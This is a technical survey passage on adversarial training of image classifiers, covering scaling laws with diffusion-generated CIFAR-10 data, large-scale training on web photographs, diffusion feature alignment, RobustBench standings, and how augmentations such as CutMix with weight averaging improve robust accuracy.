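Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights. They generated the training images with EDM and two related models, varying the model and the number of sampling steps to make seven sets of images with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. Each network trained on between 5 million and 100 million images, with almost no repeats and no original CIFAR-10 images. The rest of the recipe followed Wang, Pang and colleagues, with the TRADES loss at β = 5 and a budget of 8/255.

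Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images from the number of weights N, the number of images D and the FID:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the same quality. A higher FID, which indicates poorer images, raises E. It also lowers B, so adding more images reduces the loss by less.

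A second fit converts the loss to robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which gives results about 1 point higher than AutoAttack:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

For a network with 267 million weights (the size of a WRN-70-16) and 100 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561. They add up to a loss of 0.733, which converts to a robust accuracy of 70.8%. The last term, the floor, makes up about three quarters of the loss. The table shows what the formula predicts when one or more inputs change.

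| Weights | Images | FID | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 0.733 | 70.8% |
| 534 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 0.724 | 71.5% |
| 267 million | 200 million | 1.65 | 0.717 | 72.0% |
| 267 million | 100 million | 6.79 | 0.811 | 65.0% |
| 267 million | 100 million | 0 | 0.686 | 74.3% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
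| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

Bartoldson and colleagues left two image sets out of the fit, and the formula predicted the losses on them accurately. It was a poor fit for the set with an FID of 35.54, so they developed a longer formula that covers all seven sets and leads to similar conclusions. Both formulas predict the TRADES loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images, so neither predicts clean accuracy separately.

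### Dividing the computation between weights and images

Training these networks takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

Doubling the weights takes the same amount of computation as doubling the images, but in the table the extra images add 1.2 points of robust accuracy and the extra weights only 0.7. The network in the first row is therefore too large for its number of images. To make the best use of more computation, weights and images should grow at nearly the same rate. With 100 times the computation, the best network has about 9 times as many weights and trains on about 11 times as many images.

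Poor images shift this balance towards larger networks. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the best allocation from their training curves, without the formula. By that estimate, the best use of 100 times the computation includes about 7 times as many images when the FID is 1.76, but only 3.5 times as many when it is 35.54.

They tested the advice by training a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million weights, with about as much computation as Wang, Pang and colleagues had used for their best WRN-70-16. Because the network was smaller, it could train on more than three times as many images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network, and its clean accuracy was almost the same (93.11% versus 93.25%). Once trained, it also takes less than a third of the computation to run.

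Their best model, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights, trained on 500 million images, of which 300 million were distinct. It had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The formula gives 73.6% under the slightly weaker PGD attack, which is close, although this run also mixed in original CIFAR-10 images. The model's robust accuracy was 3 points higher than that of the best earlier WRN-70-16, but its clean accuracy was only 0.4 points higher.

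Another model, trained on 300 million generated images and no original ones, reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy. At this scale, a classifier apparently no longer needs to train on the original images, although the generators still do.

### The predicted ceiling

A generator with an FID of zero would provide an unlimited supply of images with the same statistics as real CIFAR-10 images. Even with such a generator, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, compared with about 84% for the best generator in the study.

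The 90% figure is a long extrapolation, because the best model measured is 16 points below it. It also depends on which version of the formula is used, since the longer version has a floor of 0.52 at an FID of zero, which the same conversion turns into about 87%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted both versions only to wide residual networks trained with one recipe, so a better architecture or training method could have a different limit.

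The estimated amount of computation needed to approach the ceiling is a stronger reason to doubt that scaling alone will be enough. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human accuracy on attacked images, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is about a billion times the computation used for their best model, which took a little over 10^21 FLOPs, and it would keep 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 busy for about 3,000 years.

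### People classifying the attacked images

One possible reason for a ceiling below 100% is that the attack sometimes removes the evidence of the correct class. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the original images.

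On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming that the people and GPT-4 would also have been right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers chose the correct label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class, as with a horse that looked like a dog after the attack. The other invalid images showed nothing clearly recognisable.

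Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. A robust accuracy of 100% at 8/255 may therefore be the wrong target, because a model would have to contradict what people see in some images, for example by labeling an image a horse when people see a dog.

The attack caused only some of the human errors. Average human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, which implies that people misclassified between 11% and 15% of the unaltered images. On that basis, the attack accounts for about 6 points of the 9.5-point gap between human accuracy and 100%. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are hard to recognise even unaltered.

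The close match between human accuracy and the formula's ceiling may also be partly luck. Three people from one research team are a small sample. The human figure also isn't a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the attack targeted the network, and one designed against people might fool them more often. The study is better evidence that there are many invalid images than that the limit is exactly 90%.

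Invalid images could also affect clean accuracy if they occur in training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the ten-step attack used in training turned one image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. A network trained to label such an image "horse" learns to ignore features that normally identify dogs. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens or how much it lowers clean accuracy.

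### Training on a billion photographs

For ImageNet, researchers can draw on much bigger collections of real photographs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a method they called AdvXL to train on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web.

The images have captions instead of class labels, so the training objective has to use text. AdvXL converts each caption into a list of numbers with a text encoder that an earlier project had trained to match images with captions. It keeps this encoder fixed and trains an image network to produce a similar list for the matching image. The attack alters the image to make the two lists less similar, and training adjusts the image network to make them similar again.

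Full adversarial training on so many images would have taken too much compute, so most of the training used small images and a weak attack. The largest models trained first on 5.12 billion images, counting repeats, at 84×84 pixels with two PGD steps, then on 38.4 million at 224×224 with three steps, and finally on 6.4 million at 336×336. Wang, Li and colleagues estimated that using full-size images and the stronger attack throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

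In a test on ImageNet alone, starting training with 112×112 images cut computation by about three quarters, but lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 73.0% and robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%.

The researchers also varied the dataset, training length and network. All the networks are vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence. ViT-H is larger than ViT-L. The table gives the number of images processed in the first stage, including repeats, and robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255.

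| Network | Dataset added to ImageNet | Images processed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million images) | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M (400 million images) | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
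| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of more varied data, because the network and the amount of training are the same. The larger dataset added 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.4 points of robust accuracy. Training on it for longer added another 1.4 and 2.2 points, whereas longer training on ImageNet alone gave diminishing gains. The larger network was only 0.2 points more robust than the smaller one when both were trained on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points more robust with ImageNet-21K.

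The largest model, a ViT-g with about a billion weights, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The most robust earlier model in the paper's comparison, trained on ImageNet alone, reached 78.9% and 59.6%. The ViT-g also had five times as many weights and took about 12 times as much computation, so the extra photographs are responsible for only part of the gain.

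AdvXL's 71.0% is not comparable with the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues, because the CIFAR-10 budget is twice as large.

### Generated images for ImageNet

Synthetic images may be able to match web photographs on ImageNet. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after scaling up both the synthetic data and the model. The loss oscillated during training and the model began to overfit to adversarial examples, so they proposed ways to reduce both problems.

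Their abstract does not give the perturbation budget or the clean accuracy, and both matter for a comparison with AdvXL. If the budget was the usual 4/255, the two results are practically equal, because Wang, Li and colleagues tested on 5,000 images and a half-point difference could be due to chance in a sample of that size. The 71.54% would be a weaker result if the budget was smaller.

In a controlled comparison at 4/255, Huang and colleagues trained two networks with and without 4 million images from a diffusion model and averaged the results over three runs. The generated images raised the clean accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, from 71.9% to 74.4% and its robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3%. For the transformer ViT-B/16, clean accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.7% and robust accuracy from 51.6% to 54.9%.

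These gains may partly reflect a weak baseline. In their comparison table, Wang, Li and colleagues list an earlier ConvNeXt-B that reached 76.0% clean and 55.8% robust accuracy after about 300 epochs of training on ImageNet alone. Huang and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt-B for 100 epochs, and even with generated images it was less accurate on both measures. A longer or better-tuned run without generated images might have achieved much of the same gain.

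Both of Huang and colleagues' networks also started from the weights of DINOv3, a family of image models pre-trained without labels on a very large collection of photographs. Outside data had therefore influenced the networks before adversarial training began. A ViT-B/16 trained from scratch reached 70.7% clean and 48.1% robust accuracy, compared with 74.7% and 54.9% for the one that started from DINOv3 and used generated images.

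### Using the diffusion model's internal features

A diffusion model that generates training images can also help the classifier directly. To remove noise from an image, it has to compute features that describe what the image shows. Huang and colleagues trained the classifier to produce similar features, in four steps:

1. Attack the image as usual and record the classifier's internal features for the attacked version.
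2. Add a little random noise to the unaltered image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model and record the output of a middle layer.
3. Pass the classifier's features through a small extra network that converts them to the diffusion model's format.
4. Add a penalty to the training loss that falls as the two sets of features become more similar.

The full loss is

L = L_adversarial − λ · cos( g(h(x′)), d(x) )

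h(x′) stands for the classifier's features for the attacked image, d(x) for the diffusion model's features for the original image with added noise, and g for the small converting network. The cosine is 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction. Huang and colleagues set the weight λ to 1.2. They discard the diffusion model and the converting network after training, so the classifier runs as fast as before. Training took about 4% longer on the CIFAR sets and 13% longer on ImageNet.

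The ImageNet results below show feature alignment and generated images separately and together, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Network | Generated images | Feature alignment | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | none | no | 71.91% | 49.40% |
| ConvNeXt-B | none | yes | 74.53% | 51.77% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | no | 74.40% | 54.34% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | yes | 76.30% | 56.42% |
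| ViT-B/16 | none | no | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| ViT-B/16 | none | yes | 76.23% | 52.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | no | 74.67% | 54.88% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | yes | 76.86% | 55.53% |

Alignment raised clean accuracy at least as much as the generated images did, but raised robust accuracy only about half as much. Combining the two gave the best results for both networks.

On CIFAR-10, alignment improved clean accuracy less as the number of generated images grew. Without generated images, it raised a WRN-34-10's clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and its robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. With 20 million generated images, it raised a WRN-28-10's clean accuracy by 0.7 points and its robust accuracy by 0.6 points. The features and the images come from the same diffusion model, so the classifier probably learns some of the same things from both.

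The highest CIFAR-10 result came from a transformer, ViT-B/2, trained with 50 million generated images. Alignment raised its clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13% and its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. Its robust accuracy is then 1.7 points lower than that of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, but its clean accuracy is almost 1.5 points higher.

Features from other models didn't work as well as the diffusion model's. Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on noisy images and used its features as the target, which gave 62.62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.35% without alignment and 64.09% with the diffusion model's features. On ImageNet, training collapsed within a few epochs when they used features from DINOv3 or two other pre-trained models, even with a much smaller λ. Learning to remove noise seems to produce features that suit adversarial training,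 although it isn't clear which of their properties matter.

### Whether image quality is the main cause

Huang and colleagues suggested that image quality might not be the main reason generated images help. On CIFAR-10, the number of principal components of a classifier's features needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy fell from 14 to 11 when they added generated images. They linked this to earlier findings that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. They proposed that clear, typical examples help a network find features that generalise, and that realism matters less, but they left testing this idea to future work.

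The results of Bartoldson and colleagues are evidence that image quality matters. In the worked case with 100 million images, lowering the FID from 6.79 to 1.65 raises predicted robust accuracy by almost 6 points. Adding images can't make up for a higher FID, because the FID limits how high robust accuracy can go. At an FID of 6.79, even a network of unlimited size trained on unlimited images would level off at about 76%.

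The two positions are easier to reconcile for the best generators. Raising FID from 1.65 to 1.82 lowers the prediction by only 0.3 points, so other properties of the images could easily matter more than small differences in quality. FID also worsens when a generator omits some kinds of image, so it doesn't measure realism alone. And Bartoldson and colleagues varied FID mostly by cutting sampling steps, which may also have made the images harder to classify. A direct test would compare image sets that have the same FID but differ in how easy they are to classify.

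*Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) points to a third property, similarity to the test images. It reports that synthetic data helped most on the test images that most resembled the synthetic ones. Training on only the 1% or so of synthetic images most similar to the test set could give about the same robust accuracy as training on all of them. Selecting images this way requires access to the test set, so the result doesn't show that 1% would be enough for new photographs. But it raises the possibility that part of the measured gain is specific to the benchmark's test images.

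### The leaderboards in 2026

In April 2026, the top three entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 all depended on generated images:

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% | 300 million |
| 3 | WRN-82-8, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.11% | 71.59% | 300 million |

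MeanSparse modifies the internal activations of an already trained network. The modified network's robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the modification lowered it to 73.10%.

On CIFAR-100, the WRN-70-16 that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained in 2023 with 50 million generated images still ranked first on RobustBench. A MeanSparse model was second, with robust accuracy 0.4 points lower. The 21st-place entry, which used no generated images, had 64.32% clean and 31.13% robust accuracy, both about 11 points below the leader.

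The leaderboard's column for extra data doesn't identify models trained on generated images. It lists the top CIFAR-10 model as using no extra data, and the model's 300 million generated images appear only in the note under the title. Filtering by that column therefore doesn't exclude models trained on more than CIFAR-10 alone.

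## Cropping, mixing and other image operations during training

Image operations such as cropping and mixing don't require collected photographs or a generative model, and they are standard in ordinary training. In adversarial training, researchers long used only small crops and flips, because stronger operations such as cutout and mixup gave no more robust accuracy than early stopping. Since 2021, researchers have found ways, through experiments, to make the stronger operations useful.

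### What each operation does to an image and its label

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) compared most of the common operations on CIFAR-10 in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*. The sizes and proportions below are their settings for 32×32 images.

- A flip mirrors the image from left to right, usually with probability one half. The label stays the same.
- A padded crop adds a border of 4 pixels on each side and cuts a random 32×32 square out of the resulting 40×40 image. The square has 81 possible positions, so crops and flips together give up to 162 versions of an image, all with the same label.
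- Cutout fills a 16×16 square with the average pixel values of the dataset. The centre of the square can be anywhere in the image, so part of the square may fall outside. The label stays the same.
- MixUp adds two images pixel by pixel, with weights λ and 1 − λ, and mixes their labels with the same weights. It draws λ from a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.2, which mostly gives values close to 0 or 1.
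- CutMix pastes a square from a second image over the first and weights the two labels by the area that each image occupies.
- AutoAugment applies operations such as rotations and colour changes, following rules that a search algorithm has tuned for clean accuracy in ordinary training. The label stays the same.
- RandAugment does without the search. It applies N operations, chosen at random from a fixed pool, with a common strength M. The label stays the same.

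Suppose CutMix pastes a 16×16 square from a dog photo onto a 32×32 cat photo. The square covers 256 of the 1,024 pixels, so the new label is 75% cat and 25% dog. If the square extends past the edge and only 192 of its pixels fall inside the image, the label is 81.25% cat and 18.75% dog.

With the 75/25 label, a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.3 has a cross-entropy loss of −0.75 log 0.6 − 0.25 log 0.3 = 0.68. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the probabilities match the label. The attack then perturbs the whole composite image, including the pasted square, to raise this loss. If it lowers the two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.1, the loss rises to 1.26.

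The image operation has to come before the attack. Rebuffi and colleagues also tried attacking first, which worked significantly worse because pasting a square over an attacked image destroys part of the perturbation, so the network trains on a weaker attack.

### How much crops and flips contribute

In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) measured the effect of two common image operations, crops and flips, by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. Without any image operations, the network had 67.2% clean accuracy and 22.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Flips raised these figures to 72.3% and 28.7%, and adding padded crops raised them further to 74.1% and 34.4%.

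This was a restricted setting, and even the best of these networks was weak. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 with crops and flips that reached 82.41% clean accuracy and about 50% robust accuracy. But crops and flips help in stronger training recipes too:

| Experiment on CIFAR-10 | Clean, no operations | Robust, no operations | Clean, simple operations | Robust, simple operations |
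|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozyra and Reinert, ResNet-18 | 67.2% | 22.0% | 74.1% | 34.4% |
| Addepalli and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 76.32% | 43.20% | 82.41% | 50.00% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | – | 42.27% | – | 53.66% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WRN-28-10 with averaged weights | – | 49.74% | 84.32% | 54.44% |

The three groups used slightly different attacks, all strong. Robust accuracy rose by about 5 to 12 points, more than most later refinements have added.

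The TASER experiment also shows that a gain measured without image operations may not hold when they are used. Kozyra and Reinert tested a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input. The penalty uses a diffusion model's estimate of where real images are common. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.4 points without image operations, but by only 1.3 points with flips. With flips and crops, it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 12.2. The diffusion model may give poor guidance on cropped images, but the experiment didn't isolate that cause.

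### Why stronger operations seemed useless

Addepalli and colleagues explained the failure of stronger operations with a general bound on how well a classifier trained on one kind of data does on another:

test error ≤ error on altered images + ½ · d + λ

Here d measures how far the altered images are from the test images, and λ is the combined error of the best single classifier on both sets. Varied training images reduce overfitting, which lowers the first term. But altering the images more strongly increases d, and λ is large if the network is too small to handle both kinds of image.

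Adversarial training makes both problems worse. The network has to classify each image and also keep its predictions stable around it, which leaves less capacity for difficult versions. The distance also matters more because attacks alter pixels. A photograph and a recoloured copy may produce similar features deep inside a network, but their pixel values differ greatly, and so do the perturbations that fool the network. Learning to withstand attacks on the recoloured copy may therefore help little with attacks on the original.

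Addepalli and colleagues trained some networks on CIFAR-10 with only crops and flips, and others with AutoAugment added. They then tested each network on both ordinary and AutoAugmented test images. They used the GAMA attack, which gave robust accuracies about 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack.

| Network | Training images | Clean, ordinary test | Robust, ordinary test | Clean, altered test | Robust, altered test |
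|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | crops and flips | 82.41% | 50.00% | 63.79% | 37.07% |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAugment | 82.54% | 48.11% | 76.40% | 43.22% |
| WRN-34-10 | crops and flips | 86.71% | 55.58% | 68.24% | 40.83% |
| WRN-34-10 | AutoAugment | 86.80% | 53.99% | 82.64% | 48.98% |

Both difficulties appear in these results. The altered images are hard to fit, since even the networks trained on them classified fewer than half correctly under attack. What those networks learned also carried over imperfectly to ordinary images. They did much better on altered images but lost 1.6 to 1.9 points of robust accuracy on ordinary ones. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The bound is weaker evidence than the table, because it only limits how high the test error can be and doesn't predict whether a particular operation will help.

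### CutMix with averaged weights

Rebuffi and colleagues made stronger operations useful by combining them with weight averaging. After every training step, the program updates a second copy of the weights, θ′, which is a running average of the trained weights θ:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

The copy doesn't influence training and replaces the trained weights only at test time. With τ = 0.999 and batches of 512 images, about the last seven epochs account for half of the average.

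Averaging the weights can replace averaging the predictions of several networks, and it takes less computation. If the networks make different mistakes, a majority can correct many of them. The two kinds of averaging give the same result if predictions change linearly with the weights, and Rebuffi and colleagues argued that this is roughly true of adversarially trained networks near the end of training.

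The averaged networks should be equally good and make different mistakes for the average to help. Robust overfitting makes them unequal, because the later weights are worse than the earlier ones. With padded crops alone, robust accuracy was highest at τ = 0.9925, where roughly the last epoch makes up half of the average. Longer averages included too many overfitted versions. CutMix kept robust accuracy level after the learning rate dropped, so longer averages were always better.

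The second condition also held. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions of a network from the same run, all with about the same robust accuracy. On the 10,000 test images, each version made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made.

A test with separately trained networks supports this explanation. Averaging the predictions of two networks trained with CutMix gave 56.35% robust accuracy, 3.82 points more than one of them alone. Two networks trained with padded crops reached 55.69%, 1.25 points more than the 54.44% given for a single network. But 54.44% is also the result for a network with averaged weights, so a comparison with the unaveraged network's 53.66% may be fairer. That would make the gain 2.03 points, still less than the gain with CutMix.

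These figures also explain the earlier negative results. Without weight averaging, a network trained with CutMix had about 52.5% robust accuracy, no better than one trained with padded crops. Averaging the weights raised the CutMix network's robust accuracy to 57.50% but improved the padded-crop network's by less than 1 point. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* also reports gains of up to 5.79 points from averaging the weights of networks trained with MixUp.

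All the networks in the next table use averaged weights, so each row shows the effect of CutMix alone. The perturbation budget is 8/255 except where the table gives an ℓ2 budget.

| Dataset | Network | Clean, padded crops | Robust, padded crops | Clean, CutMix | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 50.52% | 80.57% | 52.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 52.52% | 83.35% | 54.80% |
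| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 54.44% | 86.09% | 57.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 86.02% | 57.17% | 87.25% | 60.07% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | WRN-28-10 | 88.60% | 72.56% | 91.35% | 76.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 59.05% | 28.75% | 62.97% | 30.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 59.65% | 30.62% | 65.76% | 33.24% |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 92.87% | 56.83% | 94.52% | 57.32% |
| TinyImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 53.27% | 21.83% | 53.69% | 23.83% |

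CutMix raised robust accuracy in every row and clean accuracy in all the wide networks. The two smaller networks lost 1.3 and 2.6 points of clean accuracy, as expected if they lacked the capacity for the harder images. On SVHN, robust accuracy rose by only half a point. Many SVHN images contain neighbouring digits, and a pasted square makes it even less clear which digit the label refers to.

### Which operations help most

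Rebuffi and colleagues also tried other operations on the WRN-28-10, again with averaged weights:

| Operation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Padded crop | 84.32% | 54.44% |
| RandAugment | 86.65% | 55.46% |
| MixUp | – | 55.62% |
| AutoAugment | 86.51% | 55.68% |
| RandAugment without three harmful operations | 86.30% | 56.51% |
| CutMix | 86.09% | 57.50% |
| CutMix and the reduced RandAugment | – | 58.09% |

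For clean accuracy, though, RandAugment and AutoAugment did slightly better than CutMix. AutoAugment also raised robust accuracy in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiment, but lowered it in Addepalli and colleagues' experiment. Both groups averaged the weights, but Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs rather than 110, which may have given the network more time to fit the altered images.

Pasting part of one image into another (CutMix) worked better than blending two whole images (MixUp). CutMix and Cutout were most effective with large squares, about 20 pixels wide, which cover 39% of the image. MixUp was most effective with light blending, which kept the result close to one of the original images. Rebuffi and colleagues suggested that robust training needs intact low-level features, such as edges and textures. CutMix preserves these inside each region, while MixUp superimposes the two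 images everywhere.

To test this idea, they trained the network with one RandAugment operation at a time and compared its robust accuracy with the median for all 15 operations. With Invert, which turns the image into a negative, robust accuracy was 5 to 7 points below the median. With Posterize, which reduces the number of brightness levels, it was 4 points below at the higher of two strengths. With Solarize, which inverts only the bright pixels, it was 2 points below at the lower strength but slightly above at the higher one. Removing all three operations from RandAugment raised robust accuracy by about 1 point and lowered clean accuracy by 0.35 points.

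The results for Invert and Posterize fit the explanation, but most of the other operations were within 1 point of the median. Rebuffi and colleagues used a validation set of 1,024 images, so differences that small could easily be due to chance.

### Hardness and diversity

The operations differ in how difficult they make an image and in how many different versions they produce. Li and Spratling (2023) defined these properties, hardness and diversity, separately and measured their effects on adversarial training. *AROID* (2023), which builds on their results, describes hardness as how difficult the altered images are for the network under attack. Diversity is the number of distinct alterations used in training, and more of them make the effective training set larger.

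Both properties reduce robust overfitting, but images that are harder than the network can fit lower clean accuracy and can lower robust accuracy too. An operation that stops the late decline in robust accuracy may therefore still produce a worse network. The best level of hardness depends on the network and the training recipe, so *AROID* trains a second model to choose the operations for each image as training proceeds.

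Li and Spratling designed CropShift to add diversity without too much hardness. Zhao and colleagues describe it as keeping a random crop of the image and filling the rest with zeros. The crop keeps its original colours and textures, so CropShift also fits the idea that robust training needs intact low-level features.

Their combined scheme, IDBH, consists of CropShift, a set of colour and shape changes called ColorShape, and random erasing, which replaces a region with the average pixel value or random values. In *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023), the clean accuracy and both measures of robust accuracy of networks trained with IDBH changed by less than 1 point between the best epoch and the end of training, so IDBH left little robust overfitting. With a training recipe the paper proposes, the best epoch was the last one. Averaging the weights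 then raised all three accuracies by another 0.5 to 0.8 points, which agrees with Rebuffi and colleagues' finding that averaging works well once overfitting is gone.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) also reports evidence that diversity matters, from training a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes. When RandAugment operations were applied one at a time, only Contrast raised robust accuracy, and Solarize, AutoContrast and Equalize clearly lowered it. Yet including those three in the full pool still improved robustness. This conflicts with Rebuffi and colleagues' finding that leaving out the harmful operations helped, although Solarize was the only operation that both studies identified as harmful.

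In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found much the same in hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of narrow bands of wavelengths instead of three colours. Among single operations, only Contrast noticeably raised clean accuracy, and only Rotate raised robust accuracy, and only slightly. When they enlarged the pool from 2 to 11 operations, clean accuracy tended to rise and robust accuracy rose steadily. The weak results for single operations make it less likely that a larger pool helps simply because it has a better chance of including the few useful ones.

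They then applied RandAugment to six networks on four hyperspectral datasets, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack rose in all 24 cases, by 2.5 to 36.6 points (12.5 on average). Clean accuracy changed by −0.7 to +4.6 points (+1.2 on average). For one network on the Pavia dataset, clean accuracy rose from 95.21% to 98.33% and robust accuracy from 73.98% to 97.40%.

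These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, training with RandAugment also included a loss on unattacked images, which plain adversarial training did not, so part of the clean gain may come from that loss. The loss probably doesn't explain the robust gain, because adding it lowered robust accuracy on three of the four datasets in a separate test. Second, the comparisons measure robustness only with PGD. Robust accuracy within 1 point of clean accuracy is unusual, and PGD alone can't rule out that the network merely hinders PGD's search and remains vulnerable to other attacks.

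MixUp, Cutout and CutMix gave unsatisfactory results on the hyperspectral images. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues attributed this to broken spatial continuity, since hyperspectral classifiers rely on smooth transitions between neighbouring points. The best operation for photographs may therefore not be the best for other kinds of image.

### Separate normalisation for simple and complex images

Addepalli and colleagues kept the difficult operations and changed the network so that it could process simple and complex images differently. Their method, DAJAT, trains on several versions of each image at once:

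1. Make one simple version with a padded crop and flip, and one to three complex versions that also go through AutoAugment.
2. Attack each version separately with two steps, using a budget that grows during training.
3. Pass the simple and complex versions through separate batch-normalisation layers. The versions share all the other weights.
4. Average the TRADES losses of all the versions and add a penalty for differences between the network's predictions on the unattacked versions.

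A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a feature's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Colour and contrast changes alter the statistics of the early features, so settings that suit images with complex augmentations may not suit ordinary ones. DAJAT keeps separate statistics, scales and shifts for images with simple and complex augmentations. At test time it uses only the set for simple augmentations, which produce images closer to the test images. In a trained WRN-34-10, the learned scales and shifts of the two sets differed most in the early layers and were similar in the deeper ones.

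Robustness depended on the separate layers. With separate layers and three complex versions per image, a ResNet-18 had 86.67% clean and 51.81% robust accuracy. With shared layers, clean accuracy was almost the same at 86.68%, but robust accuracy fell to 43.57%. When Addepalli and colleagues also removed the penalty for differing predictions, clean accuracy fell to 75.64% and robust accuracy to 4.20%.

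The next table compares DAJAT, using two complex versions per image, with two baselines. The first is ten-step TRADES with averaged weights and adversarial weight perturbation. This perturbation briefly shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss before each update, to make the network less sensitive to small changes in them. The second baseline is the two-step training that DAJAT uses, but with only crops and flips. All runs took 110 epochs, and each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

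| Dataset and network | Ten-step TRADES | Two-step, crops and flips | DAJAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.41%, 49.67% | 82.41%, 49.80% | 85.99%, 51.48% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.10%, 55.87% | 86.71%, 55.36% | 88.90%, 56.96% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.88%, 25.52% | 62.05%, 26.10% | 66.84%, 27.32% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 62.73%, 29.59% | 65.75%, 30.23% | 68.74%, 31.30% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes), ResNet-18 | 82.03%, 56.89% | 82.34%, 56.96% | 86.01%, 62.31% |

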